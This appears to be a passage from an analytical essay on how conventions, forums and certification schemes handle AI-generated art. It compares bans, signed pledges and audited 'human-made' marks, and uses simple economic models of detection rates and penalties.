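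A ban on any use is the easiest rule to explain but also the easiest to break by accident, as the Expo's filter showed. Nobody can tell from a finished painting whether the artist once looked at a generated sketch. A "significant part" rule allows for accidental use but leaves artists unsure what counts as significant. Examples help, and MCM Comic Con's *AI Policy* names text-to-image tools, AI music tools and code generators.

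A rule that covers only the finished image is the least demanding for artists, since they don't have to account for every reference. One Reddit forum about salsa similarly accepts AI-written recipes as long as members make the salsa and post a real photograph of it. This works well when people care mainly about the final product. Artists who object to how companies trained the generators would still see an AI-generated reference sketch as a problem.

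### Community or burden

Supporters of bans say that they preserve working relationships that are hard to rebuild. Small publishers at a convention recommend each other's games and hire each other's illustrators. Kat Southern, a designer who exhibited in June 2026, told Wargamer that having to inspect fellow traders' work for signs of AI "feels awful". A ban could spare traders some of that checking, and customers could shop without asking at every table whether AI was used. On Graffiti Kingdom, artists' uploads rose slightly after the site's ban, at least for a month or two.

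A rule may also work without much policing. Lloyd and colleagues cite earlier research in which community rules changed behaviour by making expectations clear, even where nobody enforced them effectively. Someone who generates pictures for fun and doesn't know that a forum objects will probably stop posting them there after reading the rule, but a seller who depends on the income has more reason to risk breaking it.

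Opponents reply that bans mostly catch honest people. Southern suspected many stalls at the Expo of using AI but could confirm only two. One had AI-made pictures on its banner, and the other belonged to a publisher that was "very open" about using AI. The new rule can easily deal with both, but it gives everyone else who uses AI a reason to keep quiet. The Expo panel already had a term, "Shadow AI", for people who use AI secretly because they fear the reaction.

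The penalties may not be large enough to make up for this. Suppose a publisher saves £3,000 by generating a game's art and would lose £5,000 in sales if the organisers removed the game from her stand. If she cared only about money, she would break the rule whenever she thought the chance of getting caught was below 60 percent. She could lose much more if customers heard about it and stopped buying her games elsewhere. Publicity therefore probably deters people more than removing stock does, but it also does more damage when the organisers are wrong.

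Conventions can enforce a ban more easily than forums can. They know who their exhibitors are, so a banned exhibitor can't just come back with a new account. They also have months to check. Comic-Con's art show already asks first-time exhibitors for a sample or a link to their work. UK Games Expo could ask new exhibitors for a few sketches or working files when they apply, and tell them privately whether doubtful products are allowed before anyone pays for printing. This would take up small publishers' time, but it would harm them less than learning on the first morning of the show that they have to take their only game off the table.

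## Certificates for human-made work

A human-made certificate is a mark stating that an artist made a work, or all of her work, without generative AI. An art director who can't learn much from a missing AI tag could look for one of these marks instead. BBC News found at least eight schemes in March 2026, according to PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026), and Jess Weatherbed counted at least 12 a few weeks later in The Verge's *Really, you made this without AI?*. The organisers promise buyers roughly the same thing, but some examine an artist's sketches while others give a badge to anybody who wants one.

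### Badges anyone can use

The website Made by Human offers four free badges, including one for projects people made entirely by hand and another for work "co-created" with AI. Users pick whichever badge they think fits. Nobody checks their choice, so nobody can revoke a badge that is misused. In *Anti-AI Writing, Signage, and Merchandise*, the artist Daniel Mitsui gives away copies of a sign he first made for his own website. The sign declares that he uses no generative AI in his art or writing.

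Ori Peer's badge collection, *This Film Was Made Without AI*, is free for other filmmakers to use. Peer's original badge shows two green angels with the message between them, and more than 100 artists have made their own versions in felt, paper, paint and 3D animation, It's Nice That reports. Some artists also posted time-lapse videos of themselves at work. These videos show that a person made the badge, but anyone could add that badge to a film generated entirely with AI. The project may be more useful as encouragement than as proof. Peer said that a 14-year-old British filmmaker wrote to say that seeing others unite had inspired him to keep going.

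A plain statement can be enough if buyers already trust the artist. The blogger Case Duckworth thinks people who don't use AI should "just say so" on their websites, according to Manual do Usuário's *I don’t really like the “Human-made” badging trend*. He objects to outside verification because it turns honesty into one more thing to sell.

### Signed promises

The largest scheme with a signed promise is the Human Authored mark for books, which the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched in January 2025. At first it was only for members' books with a single author, as Publishers Weekly reported, but in March 2026 the guild opened it to anyone whose books are published in the United States. By then more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*.

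According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, an author proves her identity and signs a licence agreement for each title, promising that people wrote the text. She then gets the mark and a registration number that readers can look up. Members pay nothing and others pay $10 a title, with a limit of ten titles a year unless the guild makes an exception. An outside company checks only who the author is, although Literary Hub writes that authors submit their work for outside verification. Nobody examines the book for AI text, because the guild knows of no reliable way to do it.

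The definition allows a very small amount of AI text, such as a spell-checker's corrections. Authors may also use AI for research, brainstorming and outlining. But the mark covers only the text, so a novel with a generated cover could carry it. It is therefore little help to illustrators who have lost book cover work to image generators.

The formal penalties for lying to get the mark are serious. It is a certification mark, a type of trademark that shows that goods or their providers have met certain standards (defined in USPTO's *Certification mark applications*). Someone who lies to get it breaks the licence and may also be liable for trademark infringement and consumer fraud. The guild says it can ask shops to take the book down and sue for damages. It compares the signed promise to an ordinary publishing contract, in which authors promise that their work is original and the publisher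 doesn't check with a scanner. The comparison is fair, although a publisher usually knows its author better than a reader does.

Photographers have a similar scheme called AI-Free. Applicants answer a short survey, upload part of the work and sign a declaration, according to Digital Camera World's *Photographers can now get an "AI-free" badge showing that work is human-made*. The organisers don't ask for the unedited camera file, an obvious thing to compare with the finished picture. The first 10,000 files were to be free and later ones $0.99 each, according to Gallant Culture's *Human-Made Matters*. The scheme also stores a hash of the file, so the badge stops working if anybody changes the file.

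Not By AI, which runs one of the oldest badges, told Website Planet that it also asks its free users for a pledge and doesn't vet their work. Willison (2023) noted in *Not By AI* that its rule for articles and other text allowed up to 10 percent AI output that year. A percentage limit seems hard to apply to paintings because there is no clear way to measure the AI share.

In 2023 a service called the Authenticity Initiative offered a seal and some publicity to authors who paid $50 a year and pledged not to use AI-generated content. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* (2023) questioned whether such a pledge amounts to certification, and pointed to the then-recent dispute over the cover of *Bob the Wizard*, whose artist had falsely sworn that the picture was not AI-assisted.

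### Checks on the work itself

Most of the services Weatherbed looked at ask creators to show sketches or drafts to a human auditor. This takes a lot of work, but she considers it the most reliable method available.

Proudly Human, an Australian company founded by the country's former chief scientist Alan Finkel, sells certificates to authors, artists and musicians, among others. ACU's *Australia’s former Chief Scientist says AI a threat to human creativity* describes the company's examination as "strict and rigorous", and a reporter for The Paris End gives the price as $99 for a piece of writing. In April 2026, Proudly Human (2026) announced that it had certified everything produced by Manager Tools, a business that makes podcasts, books and training courses. Certifying a business's entire output is a much bigger claim than certifying one manuscript, particularly if the business keeps producing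 new episodes.

ArtHelper's Human-Made Art mark is for visual artists, who "verify" once and can then put the badge on all their work. ArtHelper's *Art has always been human. That's worth protecting* describes a two-stage check in which detection software examines the pictures an artist submits and a staff member reviews any that it flags. If the software misses an AI-made picture, no person looks at it unless another member raises a doubt. Trusted members vote on unclear cases, and ArtHelper either accepts the picture with a public note or declines it and shows the reason.

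Membership costs $5 a month or $59.88 a year, according to ArtHelper's *Verification Guide*. (The guide says the annual plan saves $36, but at these prices it saves 12 cents.) Members are also listed above unverified artists in the company's directory. ArtHelper earns money from each artist it approves, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

Some members have wondered how the check can work. In the comments on ArtHelper's *The Human-Made Art Society*, a photographer who combines several photographs in Photoshop asked how anyone could tell from a single flattened file that he or she had taken them all. Layers and original photographs would be much better evidence of that than the results of detection software.

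| Scheme | What the organisers check | Cost | What the mark covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by Human | Nothing | Free | Whatever the user puts it on |
| Human Authored | The author's identity and signed promise | Free for members, $10 a title for others | The text of one book |
| AI-Free | A survey, part of the work and a signed promise | $0.99 a work after the free period | One work |
| ArtHelper | Pictures, with software and then staff | $5 a month | All of an artist's work |
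| Proudly Human | The work itself | $99 for a piece of writing | One work or a company's whole output |

Large companies can show how their work was made without joining a certification scheme. In October 2026 Apple promoted footage of people cross-stitching the logo for a product launch by hand. Gruber (2026), in *‘Proof-of-Human’*, credits the writer Benjamin Mayo with the term "proof-of-human video" for such footage. Sataua (2026) writes in *What Apple’s hand-embroidered product launch reveals about advertising* that Apple's handmade campaigns make the people behind the work part of the sales pitch. An illustrator can film their own work on a phone, but people can fake such videos, and clients may want a picture kept secret until it is released.

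### When a mark is worth believing

Economists would call a human-made mark a signal. Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal can carry information when people with a hidden quality find it worth the money or effort and people who lack that quality don't. Here the hidden quality is having made the picture without AI.

Suppose buyers will pay $60 more for a picture with a mark certifying that it is human-made. An honest artist spends $10 worth of time finding and uploading her sketches, so she gains $50 by applying. A cheat spends almost nothing on the application but loses $1,000 if the organisers catch him, mostly in refunds and lost customers. If they catch 10 percent of cheats, his expected loss is $100, more than the $60 he stands to gain. Cheating becomes profitable if they catch fewer than 6 percent. At 5 percent, for example, his expected loss is $50.

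More generally, let *b* be the extra money buyers pay, *h* the honest artist's cost, *k* the cheat's cost, *p* the chance of catching him and *L* his loss if that happens. The mark attracts honest artists and deters cheats when

*h* < *b* < *k* + *pL*.

Charging everyone a fee does little to separate the two groups. If both had to pay another $10, the break-even point would fall from 6 to 5 percent, but the honest artist would be $10 worse off. Requiring sketches is more useful, because the honest artist already has them and the dishonest one would have to produce a convincing set.

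The organisers can also reject an honest artist by mistake. If a mistake costs her $1,000 too, she will stop applying once the chance of one reaches 5 percent, since the expected loss then cancels her $50 gain. Doubling the penalty to $2,000 would deter cheats at a detection rate of 3 percent, but would drive her away at an error rate of 2.5 percent. A harsh penalty helps only if the organisers are good at telling cheats from honest artists.

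The free badges fail this test because a cheat has almost no chance of losing anything. A cheat could lose a lot under Human Authored, but the scheme relies mainly on readers and other authors to report misuse. ArtHelper does examine pictures, but a cheat may not lose much if it declines one and publicly explains why.

A mark that covers an artist's whole output deters an artist from passing off one generated picture better than it deters someone who generates everything. An illustrator who sells 50 pictures a year would earn an extra $3,000 from the mark, and would be foolish to risk that for one generated picture. But someone who generated all 50 would collect the same $3,000 before the organisers caught him at the end of the year. A loss of $1,000 wouldn't deter him even if he knew they would catch him.

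### Competing marks and definitions

Buyers also have to know what a mark means. Amna Khan, a consumer expert at Manchester Metropolitan University, told BBC News that competing definitions of "human-made" were confusing people, PetaPixel reported. The organisers' rival claims don't help much. VerifiedHuman, which has separate standards for writers, visual artists and musicians, calls itself "the global standard", while Proudly Human says it has the only globally recognisable symbol.

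The same picture can count as human-made under one scheme and not under another. If a photographer used a generative tool to remove a lamp-post, the photograph would fail under AI-Free, which bans removing objects with AI. ArtHelper would probably accept it, because it bars heavy generative fills "that produce the image rather than refine it". Game makers have had a similar argument about hinokodo's free "human made" icon. Some users insisted that a game shouldn't carry it unless people also wrote the code.

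It is even less clear how to treat AI that leaves no trace in the finished work. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked in The Verge whether discussing an idea with a chatbot before carrying it out by hand counts as using AI. For books, the Authors Guild says such a discussion doesn't disqualify the author. An illustrator who paints from a generated sketch might expect the same treatment, but many concept artists think such a sketch shapes the finished picture.

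A sentence under the picture saying what the artist used AI for would often be more helpful than a badge, because one badge can't suit both buyers who care about training data and buyers who just want hand-painted brushwork.

Austrian publishers told the news agency APA that a blanket "AI-free" label was unworkable, and instead adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). Private clients could also require disclosure when they commission art. They could specify in the contract whether AI-generated references are acceptable, and they would know whom to ask for a refund. A contract is less useful to somebody buying a print from a stranger.

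### Artists without a mark

Marking some human-made work can make unmarked work look more suspicious, including work by human artists who didn't apply for a mark. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 human-made pictures and 200 AI-made ones, all unlabelled, so about 17 percent of its pictures are AI-made. If 600 of the human-made pictures then get a reliable mark, the 600 unmarked pictures include all 200 AI-made ones, and the chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made doubles to 33 percent.

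In *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, Jane Friedman reports that one author raised this worry about bookshops. She expects the mark to lose its value quickly and fears that authors will falsely accuse colleagues they dislike. The Authors Guild needs people to report misuse, so it will have to deal with malicious reports as well as honest ones. According to the Reuters Institute, some writers already put typos into their work on purpose because they worry about being suspected of using AI.

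Fees make this worse for artists who sell little. ArtHelper's annual fee is about $1.20 a picture for an illustrator who sells 50 a year, but a hobbyist who sells two prints pays almost $30 for each. She may also have less time to collect evidence, or may share a computer and have lost her old files. The Human-Made Art Standard, a framework published in March 2026, is meant to avoid this problem. *How Do You Prove Art Is Human-Made?* says any artist can apply it without registration, permission or a fee.

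A cheat could apply the standard as easily as an honest artist could. A free mark can still be informative if somebody checks the work and cheats have something to lose, but then someone other than the artist has to pay for the checking. A platform could pay for it from its commission on sales, so that artists who sell more contribute more. Disabled artists may also need different rules. AI-Free has planned an exception for people who use AI only to make up for a disability.

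### Why David Revoy stopped using tags

The illustrator and comics artist David Revoy has been falsely accused of using AI and still doesn't want a human-made tag. People kept asking him which AI he had used for paintings that had taken him hours. He started adding #HumanArt and then #HumanMade to his posts, and asked his followers on the social network Mastodon which was better. Of 954 voters, 55 percent chose #HumanMade and 30 percent #HumanArt.

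In *Artificial Inteligence*, Revoy explains that their comments changed his mind. His main concern is that AI companies need human-made pictures for training, and a tag would make his easier to find. He also rejected #NoAI because he doesn't oppose AI itself and can imagine good tools trained on ethically sourced data, and because he prefers supporting things to opposing them. Many people told him that AI users should label their work instead. He thought this would be fairer, but he doesn't expect them to do it as long as hiding their methods earns them more respect and less abuse.

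A human-made hashtag could undermine the NoAI training tag that sites such as ArtStation use. But companies can already collect pictures from an illustrator's gallery without the hashtag, so leaving it off offers limited protection. Revoy accepts that companies have already used hundreds of his pictures, if not thousands, and that he can't get them back. ArtHelper says it blocks AI crawlers on its own site, but that wouldn't protect a marked picture that an artist also posts elsewhere.

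Revoy instead explains in his profile or a linked article that he doesn't use image generators. He also publishes his source files under a free licence, so anyone who doubts him can inspect the layers. This is much better evidence than a hashtag. Most commercial illustrators couldn't publish their source files, because a client who has paid for exclusive rights to a book cover won't want the layered file available to everyone.

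### The comparison with Fair Trade

Supporters of certificates often compare them to food labels. VerifiedHuman says it is "Like Fair Trade for coffee", and Proudly Human mentions both organic and fair-trade marks. The comparison is a reasonable answer to the objection that a mark is pointless without absolute proof. Shoppers can't taste whether a farmer got a fair price, and they often can't see whether a person painted a picture, but they may still find an imperfect check better than none.

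The Writers' Union of Canada opened the Canadian version of Human Authored to its almost 3,000 members in November 2026. One of the first questions put to John Degen, who worked on it, was how the scheme would verify that authors were honest. In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans*, Degen (2026) says he thinks critics are too attached to absolute proof, and he disapproves of people who secretly run other writers' work through detectors. He is right that a scheme can work without catching every cheat. In the example with the $60 premium, catching 7 percent of cheats would be enough. But a scheme has to catch some of them, and a signature alone doesn't do that. Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) argues for independent certification of music labels for the same reason.

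Fair-trade inspectors have an easier job than inspectors of human-made art. Under the Fair for Life scheme, businesses with a key role in the supply chain must get certified, and most others must at least register, according to Ecocert's *FFL Certification Process* (2025). An inspector can visit a farm, talk to workers and compare a cooperative's harvest with its sales. An illustrator may work alone at home, and watching her paint today doesn't show an inspector how she made last month's picture. Farmers in a cooperative can also share the cost of an inspection. Illustrators' associations could offer a similar arrangement, and they already know many of their members.

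Fair Trade also has better evidence that its label can increase sales. Jens Hainmueller and colleagues tested the label in 26 stores of an American supermarket chain, and reported in 2015 that sales of the two most popular bulk coffees were almost 10 percent higher with the Fair Trade label than with a placebo label.

ArtHelper tells artists that "The minute you take the mark, your work is worth more", but supports this with testimonials instead of sales figures. The Authors Guild calls its mark a competitive advantage. The 5,000 certified titles show that authors want the mark, but not that it leads readers to buy more of their books. Experiments in which people preferred work labelled as human-made are only indirect evidence that a mark increases sales, because researchers told participants who made the work, while customers have to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar badge.

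An online print shop could run the coffee test quite cheaply by certifying a few hundred pictures, showing the mark to a random half of visitors and comparing what the two halves bought. It should also count sales of unmarked human-made pictures, in case the mark only shifts sales from one artist to another.
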